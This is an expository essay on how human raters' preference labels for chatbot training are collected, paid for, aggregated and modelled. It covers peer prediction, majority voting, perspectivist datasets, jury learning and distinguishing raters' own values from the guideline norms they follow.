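Most of these rules assume that raters hold the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed. *Collective Revelation* illustrates this with the question of whether people prefer red or white wine. For honesty to pay under the Bayesian truth serum, each person's preference must come from something like a coin toss, and everyone must start with the same beliefs about how the coin is weighted. A person who prefers red would then conclude from her own preference that red is somewhat more popular than she thought.

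A rater who knows her tastes differ from other people's doesn't reason this way. Suppose she dislikes jokes about her own community and believes that 85 percent of other raters like any joke she dislikes. Under the Dasgupta and Ghosh rule, an honest "dislike" earns her 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10, and reporting "like" earns her 0.85 − 0.75 = +0.10. The penalty removes the advantage of giving the answer that is popular across all jokes, but she still gains by giving the answer that is popular for this one.

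In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction to score answers from AI models. They call the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice. They propose drawing on a large and varied pool of participants, and prove that honesty is then close to the best strategy if the participants' beliefs come from the same population and differ only within a limit. The result applies to their own scoring method, in which separate experts predict one participant's answer from another's, and it may not help a rater who knows that she belongs to a small minority.

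The rules also assume that raters agree because they hold similar views of the item. They may instead agree because they read the guidelines the same way, and a payment based only on reports can't distinguish between the two. Suppose again that the guidelines favor the reticent answer on politics and the frank one on phones, and that each topic makes up half the pairs. Left to their own tastes, 70 percent of raters would choose the frank answer on politics and 90 percent on phones.

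If the unrelated pair in the Dasgupta and Ghosh rule is drawn from the whole project, an honest peer chooses the frank answer on it 80 percent of the time. On a political pair, a rater expects to earn 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 for the frank answer and 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1 for the reticent one. On a phone pair, the frank answer earns +0.1 and the reticent one −0.1. The better-paid answer therefore depends only on the topic, whether or not she agrees with it. If every rater follows the guidelines and answers by topic, they always match on the same pair and match on half of the unrelated ones, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = +0.5.

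Here, a rule designed to reward honesty would reward raters for following the guidelines, which they could easily coordinate on because everyone had already read them. The requester would see high scores and might conclude that the labels reflect what the raters prefer. Drawing the unrelated pair from the same topic would remove the advantage of guidelines that differ only by topic, but not of guidelines that distinguish between pairs within a topic.

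Rewarding written reviews raises a similar problem, because two reviewers can agree by repeating a paper's abstract. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to estimate how well one review predicts another, then subtracts how well the abstract alone would have predicted it. A requester who wanted raters' own preferences could try something similar by subtracting the agreement predictable from the guidelines. The requester would first need to know what the guidelines imply for each pair, which is often unclear on contested topics. A rater who sincerely agreed with the guidelines would also earn little or nothing for saying so, because her answer would already be predictable from them.

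## What majority voting removes and what perspectivists propose

Payment rules influence the labels that raters submit. Requesters usually have several labels for each item, and most take a majority vote to decide which to train on and drop the others.

Majority voting corrects mistakes well. If each rater errs on a fifth of the items, independently of the others, a majority of five raters is right 94 percent of the time. But when raters disagree because their preferences differ, majority voting removes the smaller group's preference from the data.

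### How a 60/40 split becomes unanimous

Suppose a project has ten raters and 100 pairs like the voting-age one. On every pair, the same six raters prefer the frank answer and the same four prefer the reticent one. For each pair, the requester asks a random subset of the ten and keeps the majority label. The table shows the average result and the Bradley-Terry score gap that best fits the labels.

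| Raters asked about each pair | Labels for the frank answer | Labels for the reticent answer | Score gap in favor of the frank answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 67 | 33 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 74 | 26 | 1.04 |
| 7 | 83 | 17 | 1.61 |
| 9 | 100 | 0 | No limit |

If the requester kept every rater's choice, the gap between the two answers' scores would average about 0.41 however many raters were asked, and the reward model would correctly predict that 60 percent of raters choose the frank answer. With nine raters per pair and a majority vote, the training data contain no examples of the reticent answer being chosen. The training penalty then keeps shrinking as the gap grows, so the two scores move apart until training stops. Asking nine raters instead of three gives the requester more information about how raters divide, but the majority labels preserve less of it.

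Voting can also make labels inconsistent. With three raters per pair, 33 pairs get a reticent label only because two or three of the raters drawn happened to like reticence. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes the same problem in hate speech data, where two posts containing the same phrase can get opposite labels because different people rated them, even if each rater was consistent.

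Avoiding majority voting doesn't fully solve the problem. In Anthropic's 2022 data, the worker who held the conversation chose between the replies, so there was no vote. But Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jury Learning* that a model trained on separate labels still reduces its errors most by predicting the largest group's opinions.

Raters often disagree in real preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and in HelpSteer2, three to five raters judged each of about 12,000. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which they expressed only ties or slight preferences.

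### Whose labels the majority overrides

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, used kappa to measure each rater's agreement with the majority label in data on hate speech, sentiment and emotion. If voting represented everyone about equally, raters would have similar kappas. They roughly did for joy, but for disgust, 27 of 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3. About a third of the 1,481 sentiment raters also agreed very little with the majority. These figures probably understate the disagreement, since each rater's own vote counted toward the majority.

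Some of these raters may have been careless, so the researchers also compared groups in the sentiment data, where raters had reported their race, gender and politics. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The difference is small compared with the variation within each group. A random White rater would match the majority better than a random Black rater only about 55 percent of the time. Differences by gender and politics were not statistically significant.

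A comment can also be about a group that few raters belong to. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that members of a targeted group are usually well placed to judge whether a comment is harmful, because they suffer the harm and have relevant experience. By this standard, the majority is wrong when it disagrees with the targeted group.

Fleisig and colleagues trained a model to predict how offensive individual raters would find a comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. Five people had rated each comment. A model given only the text was off by an average of 0.88 points. Adding the rater's demographic details and answers to a short survey about online content cut the error to 0.69. The error in predicting the average rating among members of the targeted group fell from 0.76 to 0.59.

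These results show that knowing who a rater is helps predict her label, but they don't measure how often majorities contradict the targeted group. The text-only model also predicted individual members of targeted groups, with an error of 0.89, nearly as accurately as it predicted raters in general. The evidence that voting ignores many individual raters is therefore stronger than the evidence that it ignores any particular group.

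Small groups are still at a disadvantage in any vote. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of raters and five random raters see each comment. Members of the group will make up a majority of the five on fewer than 1 percent of comments. On 59 percent, none of the five will belong to the group, so it will have no labels to preserve.

### The case for keeping every label

Perspectivism is the view that disagreement among raters is information and should be kept. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, the requester collects many labels for each item but still reduces them to one. In the strong form, the requester keeps them all through training and testing. The simplest way to do this is to copy each item once per label, so a pair with a 6–4 split appears six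 times with one answer preferred and four times with the other.

The choice between the two matters for contested pairs. One weak method asks at least 12 raters and discards any item without a statistically significant majority, usually at least 10 to 2. If the rater pool is split 60/40 on a pair, a sample of 12 will reach that margin only about 9 percent of the time, so the method would discard most of the pairs on which raters hold different views.

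Basile and colleagues list six benefits of keeping each annotator's labels, and three are especially relevant to preference data. Some things do not fit a single category, so a single label misdescribes them. Users can see from disagreement which cases are borderline. Keeping the labels also avoids training a system that presents the majority's opinion as objective advice. Basile and colleagues extend the argument beyond matters of taste, citing a study in which kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.25 for the grading of ovarian cancer slides.

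Basile and colleagues build on Aroyo and Welty's 2015 article *Truth Is a Lie*, which challenged what its subtitle calls the "seven myths of human annotation". They cite it to support their recommendations to recruit raters with different backgrounds and to let raters say that none of the labels fits. Aroyo and Welty had found in earlier research that disagreement often reflects ambiguity in the text itself.

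As a practical remedy, Prabhakaran and colleagues urge developers to release each rater's labels, and to add background information where they can do so responsibly. Users who want a majority label can still compute it from these. Most datasets contain only one combined label per item, from which users cannot recover the individual labels. Some give the share of raters who chose each label, which shows which items are contested but not whether the same people keep dissenting. Others release each rater's labels anonymously, and a few add what raters said about their backgrounds.

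### A separate output for each rater

A developer who has each rater's labels can train a model to predict each rater separately. In the design that Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested, a shared language model turns a post into a list of 768 numbers, and a small output layer for each rater turns those numbers into that rater's predicted label. If three raters labeled a post, training on that post updates only their three output layers and the shared model. The developer can then take a majority vote of the predicted labels or keep them separate.

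They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labeled for hate speech. They scored each model with F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that were hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flagged. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | F1 for predicting the majority label | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
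| Shared model with an output for each rater | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |
| An entirely separate model for each rater | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |

A shared model that predicted each rater's label separately and then combined the predictions was slightly better at predicting the majority label than a model trained on the majority label. Training an entirely separate model for each rater worked worst, probably because each model learned only from the posts one rater had labeled. The spread among the shared model's predicted labels also tracked actual disagreement better than standard measures of a model's confidence did. A company could use that spread to send contested posts to a human moderator.

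The method needs many labels from each rater. On an emotion dataset with 82 raters, the model with separate outputs beat the one trained on majority labels on only two of six emotions. Without the 29 raters who had fewer than 1,000 labels, it did so on four, though the differences were mostly within the variation between training runs.

To get around this, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how often they agree and trains an output for each group. These models beat both majority-trained models and models of individual raters, and they take less computation than training a model for each rater. However, raters in a group may agree because they share a view of hate speech or because they learned the guidelines from the same team leader.

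### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues argue that a company often needs to know more than how raters are split. If a model predicts that 40 percent of raters will call a comment toxic, the company still doesn't know who those raters are or why they object. In their method, jury learning, the person running the classifier decides whose labels count and in what proportion.

They trained their model on 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. Most people had rated only about 20 comments, far too few to train an output layer for each rater, so the researchers borrowed a method from recommender systems, which predict whether a customer will like a film she hasn't seen. The model represents the comment, the rater and the groups she belongs to as lists of numbers, and learns how they combine to produce a rating. Labels from others in her groups help the model predict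 her ratings when it has few of her own labels, and it uses her labels to learn how she differs from those groups.

To classify a new comment, a moderator chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, for instance six women and six men. The software draws raters from the dataset who match that makeup, predicts how each would rate the comment and combines the predictions. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup and reports the median verdict, along with how often the juries differed. It can also find the smallest change in makeup that would reverse the verdict.

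Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the dataset would have supplied. These choices changed 14 percent of the classifications. The model's predictions for individual jurors were off by an average of 0.62 points on the five-point toxicity scale, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

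The jurors' votes are predictions, since nobody asks the real raters about the new comment. Fleisig and colleagues warn that this kind of modeling is no substitute for recruiting enough people from the groups concerned. Group membership is also only a rough guide to opinion. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), women agreed only modestly with one another about the toxicity of chatbot answers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38), and so did men.

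### Reward models that keep the spread

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a reward model could learn which pairs divide raters. They first trained ordinary Bradley-Terry models, one on majority labels and one on every rater's label. On MultiPref pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, the majority-trained model gave the preferred answer an average probability of 0.79, and the other model gave it 0.67.

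Keeping every label therefore made the model less certain, but its smaller score gaps didn't identify the pairs that divided raters. Given one strongly divisive pair and one on which raters agreed, the majority-trained model gave the divisive pair the smaller gap 46 percent of the time, and the model trained on every label did so 44 percent of the time. Both rates are slightly below the 50 percent expected by chance.

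Part of the difficulty is that a single score can't distinguish indifference from division. The gap between two answers may be small because raters find them about equally good, or because half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the model predict an average score μ and a spread σ for each answer. The difference between a rater's scores for A and B then follows a bell curve:

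r_A − r_B ~ Normal(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

The second term is the variance, the square of the curve's spread. The correlation ρ allows for raters who judge similar answers similarly, and the researchers estimate it from the share of ties. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a significant one. Training adjusts the model until its predicted shares are close to the raters' labels.

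Suppose that answer A leads by 0.4 on average in two pairs, but raters vary much more on one than on the other.

| Rater's label | Spread of 0.3 | Spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 0% | 29% |
| A slightly better | 37% | 19% |
| Tie | 63% | 19% |
| B slightly better | 0% | 16% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 17% |

A single-score model would record both pairs as a gap of 0.4. The new model picked out the divisive pair 62 percent of the time on MultiPref and 58 percent on HelpSteer2, and it predicted which answer raters preferred about as well as ordinary models did. This is an improvement, but the new model still misses many divisive pairs.

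Ali and colleagues examined how different ways of handling disagreement among raters affect the finished chatbot. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot responses on five-point scales. On average, 3.1 people rated each response, and they gave different ratings in about 85 percent of cases. The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, using five methods of combining the ratings. Another AI model scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses.

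| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity compared with no training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep only the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only items on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority voting did. Unanimous items made up only about 15 percent of the total. Some of the advantage of keeping every rating may come from having about three times as many training examples. But averaging, which like majority voting leaves one rating per item, did nearly as well as keeping every rating. This suggests minority ratings helped by changing the label, not only by adding data. With three raters and five possible ratings, there is often no majority, which may also have hurt the majority-vote models.

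This shows that discarding disagreement can make training less effective. The researchers measured toxicity, so the result doesn't show that the chatbots represented minority views better. They also found that models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's, less than half the difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote.

### Error, small panels and the need to decide

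Disagreement can also come from error. If all ten raters preferred the frank answer but four-fifths of their clicks were random, the labels would split 60/40 on average. A majority vote would help recover their shared preference, while a model trained to reproduce the split would learn a minority opinion that nobody held. Basile and colleagues list separating subjectivity from error as an open problem.

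Zhang and colleagues tried to separate them by examining pairs on which raters disagreed. They attributed 38 percent of disagreements in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2 at least partly to length, and smaller shares to formatting and unclear prompts. Errors in the answers, which some raters may miss or take less seriously, contributed to 14 percent in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. One disagreement could have several causes. They concluded that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, but they inferred the causes from the prompts and answers without asking the raters. A rater who chose the shorter answer may like brevity, or may have thought the guidelines asked for it.

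The task format also affects which items look contested. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people judge 720 items from Anthropic's data, with two people per item. The annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose the better of the two answers and said how much better it was. Overall agreement was similar in both formats, but only about a quarter of the items that produced wide disagreement in one format also did so in the other.

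This suggests that few items consistently divide people when the question is asked in different ways. Some of the mismatch could be chance, because two raters drawn from a divided population will often agree. Still, a developer who treats every disagreement as a lasting difference in perspective is probably wrong about many of them. Asking the same rater the same question again can help identify random answers.

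The problem is worse because few raters see each item. If a pool is split 60/40 on every pair and three random raters judge each one, they will all agree on 28 percent of the pairs, and the dataset will show no disagreement on those pairs. Basile and colleagues recommend at least 12 raters for tasks with two possible answers, which would cost four times as much as three. They accept that cost is a serious obstacle, especially for large datasets or in fields such as medicine where raters are expensive.

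Even a perfect record of disagreement doesn't settle how a chatbot should respond. If β is the weight of RLHF's penalty for drifting from the chatbot's starting behavior, the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the odds of the frank answer over the reticent one by

exp(score gap / β)

Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer, and the reward model has correctly learned the gap of 0.41. The chatbot then gives the frank answer 60 percent of the time with β = 1 and 98 percent of the time with β = 0.1. A reward model can therefore represent a split exactly and still produce a chatbot that almost always gives the answer the larger group prefers.

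Developers have to decide how to treat pairs that divide annotators. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing them from training or handling them under a separate policy, such as asking the user to clarify or refusing whenever some raters consider a request unsafe. Gordon and colleagues accept that no classifier can satisfy everyone, and want the person deploying it to choose openly whose labels it follows. These choices require information about disagreement, which majority voting discards, but that information alone doesn't determine what to choose.

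Some tasks also call for one standard. If a company uses prescriptive labeling to apply its content policy and 40 percent of raters misread the policy, the company has no reason to train its model to break it 40 percent of the time. With the cancer slides, pathologists are trying to identify facts about a tumor. Their disagreement is good evidence that a diagnosis is uncertain, which a doctor may want to know, but it doesn't make each diagnosis equally valid.

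### Labels that were not the raters' own

All these methods start from the labels that raters submitted. In the voting-age example, seven of ten raters prefer the frank answer, but if all ten follow their reading of the guidelines, nine choose the reticent one. Keeping all ten labels preserves that 9–1 split, and a reward model trained on them would correctly learn that these raters rarely disagree on such pairs. But the labels don't show that at least six of the raters who chose the reticent answer prefer the frank one. The one rater who chose the frank answer did so because she read the guidelines differently, and she may personally prefer the reticent answer.

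Paying raters for agreement can cause the same loss. If the payment leads all ten raters to report that they like a joke, a model with a separate output for each rater will learn to predict "like" for all ten. Choosing a jury from these raters wouldn't help, even if every juror disliked the joke.

Raters can also give different labels without having different values. The Gab dataset's definition of hate speech includes language that supports hateful ideology. When two of the 18 outputs in Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' model disagree about a post, the corresponding raters may differ in what they find hateful, or only in what they think counts as supporting an ideology. Basile and colleagues recommend that datasets report the instructions, any incentives and the reasons for discarding labels. That information would help users judge how far the labels could reflect raters' own views, though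 it wouldn't show which raters had set theirs aside.

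## Telling a rater's values from a followed norm

A simple model of a rater with two motives shows why, even with a full set of individual labels, we can't tell which ones report the rater's own view, and what extra information would help.

### A model with two motives

Take a version of the voting-age question in which a rater personally prefers B, the reticent answer. Her guidelines reward answers that do what the user asked, and the user asked for an opinion, so she believes the task calls for A, the frank answer. Let v be her own leaning toward A, n the strength with which the norm she perceives favors A, and w the weight she gives the norm, from 0 (she ignores it) to 1 (she follows nothing else). Then

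ln(P(A) / P(B)) = (1 − w)v + wn

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A, which equals the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. A positive value means she chooses A more often than B.

A rater whose own leaning toward A is v = −1 in log-odds would choose A 27 percent of the time if she followed only that leaning. If she followed only a norm of n = 2, she would choose A 88 percent of the time. If the norm's weight w is 0.6, the log-odds are 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 2 = 0.8, so she chooses A 69 percent of the time even though she likes it less than the other answer.

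Very different raters produce the same 69 percent.

| Rater | Own leaning v | Perceived norm n | Weight w | Would choose A on her own | Chooses A in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the frank answer and ignores the norm | 0.8 | any | 0 | 69% | 69% |
| Likes the reticent answer, mostly follows the norm | −1 | 2 | 0.6 | 27% | 69% |
| Strongly likes the reticent answer, follows only the norm | −3 | 0.8 | 1 | 5% | 69% |
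| Strongly likes the frank answer, norm pulls her back | 2 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 88% | 69% |

A reward model trained on any one of these raters would learn a score gap of 0.8. Collecting more labels of the same kind only makes the estimate of that gap more precise. With 100 labels, the estimate of 69 percent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and with 10,000 the margin is about 1 point. But all four rows predict 69 percent, so the extra labels can't show which one is correct.

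Adding raters and pairs doesn't help either. If 50 raters judge 200 pairs and a researcher knows every rater's exact log-odds on every pair, she has 10,000 numbers. From these she has to estimate 10,000 leanings, 200 norms (if all raters perceive the same ones) and 50 weights. Each additional rater adds 200 numbers and 201 unknowns.

A researcher who knows the norm still can't recover the rater's own leaning without knowing how much weight the rater gives the norm. If the norm n is 2 and the log-odds are 0.8, the rater's own leaning is 0.8 when the weight w is 0, zero when w is 0.4, and −1 when w is 0.6. So the researcher can't tell from the data which answer the rater prefers or how strongly.

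The formula assumes that a rater blends the norm with her own view on every pair. She might instead follow the norm outright on 60 percent of pairs like this one and her own view on the rest, in which case she would choose A 64 percent of the time. A researcher who knew v and n but assumed blending would estimate w at 0.52 instead of 0.6. That error is small compared with the uncertainty about v, but any estimate of w depends on an assumption about how raters combine the norm with their own views.

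### Consistency tests

One way to screen labels is to check whether each rater answers consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues propose sorting responses into four types, and assigned a type to each of the repeated PRISM ratings that disagreed.

| Type | What it means | Example of one person's scores for an identical exchange | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | She has no preference but must answer | 89 and 15 for an accurate explanation of the rules on burying a geocache | Exclude or give less weight |
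| Constructed preference | She forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 90 and 59 for a chatbot's offer to move on from the subject of slavery | Ask better questions, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The task or her inattention produced the answer | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | She holds a real view, though it may be unsettled | 63 and 85 for a chatbot agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | Use for training |

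They also describe four tests. A researcher can ask about the same item again later, reword it, reverse the order of the two answers, or compare a rater's answers to different items involving the same value. Someone with a genuine preference should answer much the same way each time. A basic version of the first test is cheap, and in their example, repeating 5 percent of a rater's items adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

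The researchers found that the typical PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56 percent of the closely similar items they rated, and the typical PluriHarms rater did so on 37 percent. These rates partly reflect how loosely the researchers defined "similar". Only 65 of the 136 PRISM cases they singled out as inconsistent involved identical responses, and a rater may have a good reason to score different responses differently.

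Ghafouri and colleagues then used PluriHarms to test whether inconsistent raters affect the combined labels. They grouped the prompts by type of harm, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they compared how much her scores varied within these groups with how much they varied within random groups of her own scores, and counted her as consistent if the ratio of the first to the second was low. According to the paper's summary, filtering out the inconsistent raters reverses the majority harm label on 18.6 percent of prompts and shifts average scores by 13.2 points out of 100.

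The appendix supports smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of raters, who scored prompts as more harmful, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. For the majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11 percent), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7 percent). The 18.6 percent appears to be the sum of these two percentages.

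The ratio is also a doubtful measure of consistency. PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and severe prompts on the same subjects. A rater who scores every prompt about self-injury at 80 gets a lower ratio than one who reads more carefully and gives 20 to prompts from people asking how to avoid the risks and 80 to the rest. Filtering on this ratio may therefore remove raters who draw distinctions. Since these raters also tend to give lower harm scores, the remaining labels would have higher harm scores on average. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves the reward models trained on the labels.

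A rater who always applies the guidelines passes any check of self-consistency, including the repeat test and the other three. She ignores small changes in wording and order because the guidelines don't mention them, and she takes the same position across related items because the guidelines cover them all.

The repeat test can favor norm followers. A rater who chooses A with probability p gives the same answer on two separate occasions with probability p² + (1 − p)². For the rater who likes the reticent answer, that probability depends on how much weight she gives the norm.

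| Weight on the norm | Chooses A | Gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (own view only) | 27% | 61% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 57% |
| 1 (norm only) | 88% | 79% |

A rater looks most reliable when she ignores her own view completely and follows the norm. When her view and the norm favor opposite answers equally strongly, she answers as if at random. Ghafouri and colleagues would read the resulting repeat rate of near 50 percent as a likely sign of a non-attitude, even though she has a definite view and a clear idea of the norm. A requester who keeps only the most consistent raters would drop her first.

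The paper also lists predicting people's behavior as a sign of genuine preferences, but its tests leave this out. A researcher could record which chatbot answers a rater accepts when she asks questions for her own purposes, then compare those choices with her labels. This would separate many raters who follow norms from those who report their own views, provided that being watched doesn't make them choose as they would when labeling.

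### Datasets that asked for people's own judgment

PRISM and PluriHarms both asked people for their own judgment. If those people did as asked, w is close to 0 and their ratings measure v.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers wrote no guidelines on what makes a response good. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers steered some conversations toward values or controversy. They rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't display it, so that people wouldn't anchor on earlier numbers.

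In a survey before the conversations, participants also stated how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy. Afterward, they said how much each quality had mattered in choosing their favorite reply. The two sets of answers correlated only weakly. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain the gap. Participants had no rulebook for either set of answers, so perceived norms need not be the cause. A person's preferences may differ between a general question and a particular reply, in which case there is no single v for a researcher to recover.

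In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, so raters can be compared. They set the ends of the scale with two examples, a question about the weather in Seattle (0) and a request for help with child trafficking (100). Participants placed everything else between them according to their own values and judgment.

Having everyone rate the same items helps because a norm that everyone shares cancels out when a researcher compares two people. If two raters perceive the same norm and give it the same weight, the difference between their log-odds is

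(1 − w)(v₁ − v₂)

With w = 0.6, raters whose leanings differ by 1 point would differ by 0.4 in the data. This understates the gap but preserves its direction, while the average of their answers could lean the opposite way from their values. Differences between raters can therefore be better evidence about values than the average.

Li and colleagues found such differences. People who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher harm scores on average, and more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. Traits like these explained only 2.3 percent of the variation in scores, or 6.9 percent when the researchers let traits combine, while features of the prompts explained 27.3 percent. If everyone had applied only one shared norm, traits should have explained nothing. The scores therefore probably reflect something personal, but not necessarily values. Liberal and conservative raters,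 for example, may have different ideas of what researchers count as harmful.

Neither dataset can test this because neither asked participants what they thought the researchers, or other people, would answer.

### Asking one person for both answers

The most direct design asks each rater three questions about similar items: the ordinary labeling question, which answer she herself prefers, and which answer the policy or most people would favor. If the second question measures v and the third measures n, the weight follows from the formula:

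w = (log-odds of the label − v) / (n − v)

Our rater would choose A 69 percent of the time when labeling as usual, 27 percent when giving her own preference and 88 percent when giving the policy's. The log-odds are 0.8, −1 and 2, so w = (0.8 − (−1)) / (2 − (−1)) = 0.6. The researcher now knows that most of the rater's labels go against her own view.

The calculation fails when v and n are equal, since the denominator is then zero. A rater who agrees with the policy gives the same answer whichever motive she follows, so researchers can't infer her motive from her choice. They need items on which raters' own views differ from the norm, and many such items for each rater, because one choice isn't enough to estimate a probability.

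The design depends on raters being able to set the norm aside when a researcher asks them to. If our rater still gives it a weight of 0.2 when asked for her own view, she reports a preference for A 40 percent of the time instead of 27 percent. The researcher then estimates v as −0.4 and w as 0.5, underestimating both her dislike of the frank answer and the norm's influence on her labels. These errors may be larger if a rater thinks her employer can see her private answers.

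It also assumes that her guess about the norm isn't influenced by her own view. But people tend to think others agree with them, and the Bayesian truth serum depends on this tendency. If her stated norm were 80 percent the norm she perceives and 20 percent her own leaning, it would be 1.4 instead of 2, and the researcher would estimate w as 0.75.

Raters' inconsistency also complicates the comparison. Our rater's label and her own preference would differ on 59 percent of pairs, but her answers would differ on 43 percent even if she were asked the ordinary question twice. Researchers therefore have to repeat one of the questions unchanged to measure this inconsistency. They should also vary the order of the questions and spread them over several sessions, because a rater who is asked for her own view and then immediately for the policy's may exaggerate the difference or try to appear consistent.

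### Predicting what other groups would find offensive

In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers two of these questions: whether comments on CNN, Fox News and MSNBC videos offended them personally, and whether the comments would offend people with other political affiliations. They call the second judgment vicarious offense. About 20 people, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents, judged each of the 2,310 comments.

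The researchers then compared each group's majority label with the other groups' guesses about it. The table shows Cohen's kappa for guesses about Democrats.

| Comparison | General comments | Comments on abortion | Comments on guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans' guesses and Democrats' own labels | 0.38 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Independents' guesses and Democrats' own labels | 0.46 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
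| Republicans' guesses and Independents' guesses | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

On abortion, Republicans and Independents agreed fairly well about what would offend Democrats, but their guesses matched Democrats' own labels no better than chance. People can thus share a mistaken idea of another group's standard. If a requester paid Republicans and Independents to label on Democrats' behalf, their agreement would make the labels look reliable even though the labels didn't match Democrats' judgments.

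The mismatch could also come from the Democrats' labels. On abortion comments, those labels agreed with Republicans' own labels at only 0.05 and with Independents' at 0.03, while Republicans and Independents agreed with each other at 0.36. Democrats may have seen these comments differently, or the majority label from a small group of Democrats may have been a noisy measure of Democrats' views. Noise is plausible because individuals within each group often disagreed. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the dataset, reports Krippendorff's alphas of 0.18 for Democrats, 0.14 for Republicans and 0.21 for Independents when people rated their own offense.

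A rater responds to the norm as she perceives it, so the two-motive model should use her guess about the norm as the value of n, even if nobody holds that norm. A researcher introduces error by using the written guidelines or other raters' actual answers instead.

Pandita and colleagues also found that Republicans agreed more with one another when guessing for another group than when speaking for themselves, on every measure of within-group agreement. Democrats agreed more with one another when guessing for Independents too, but the results were mixed when they guessed for Republicans. This fits the idea that people draw on a common stereotype when they predict others, but their views vary more when they speak for themselves.

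But Pandita and colleagues, drawing on the Bayesian truth serum, argue that asking people about another group gives them some distance and so brings out more honest perceptions of the topic. If so, a vicarious answer partly reveals the rater's own opinion, whereas in the three-question design it is meant to measure the norm. Both readings could be partly true, and the dataset can't show how far each one holds because it contains no independent measure of what raters privately thought.

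Vicarious offense is also an imperfect proxy for the norms that matter in preference labeling, because predicting what Republicans would find offensive is different from predicting what the requester wants or what other raters on the project will choose. The study can't be used to estimate w because it didn't include an ordinary labeling task under a policy.

"Your own view" can have more than one meaning. Weerasooriya and colleagues asked raters whether each comment should be allowed on social media. Among general comments that their own group had marked as offensive, Democrats and Republicans each wanted to remove 23 percent and Independents 17 percent, so each group would still allow most of the comments it found offensive. A researcher who asks for a rater's own view of a chatbot's answer has to specify whether that means the rater's reaction to the answer or the rater's opinion of what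 the chatbot should say.

### Changing the weight at random

Asking raters about norms may make them think about norms. Researchers can avoid this by instead randomly assigning raters to conditions that should make them rely on the norm more or less. Röttger and colleagues did something close to this in their experiment with three prompts.

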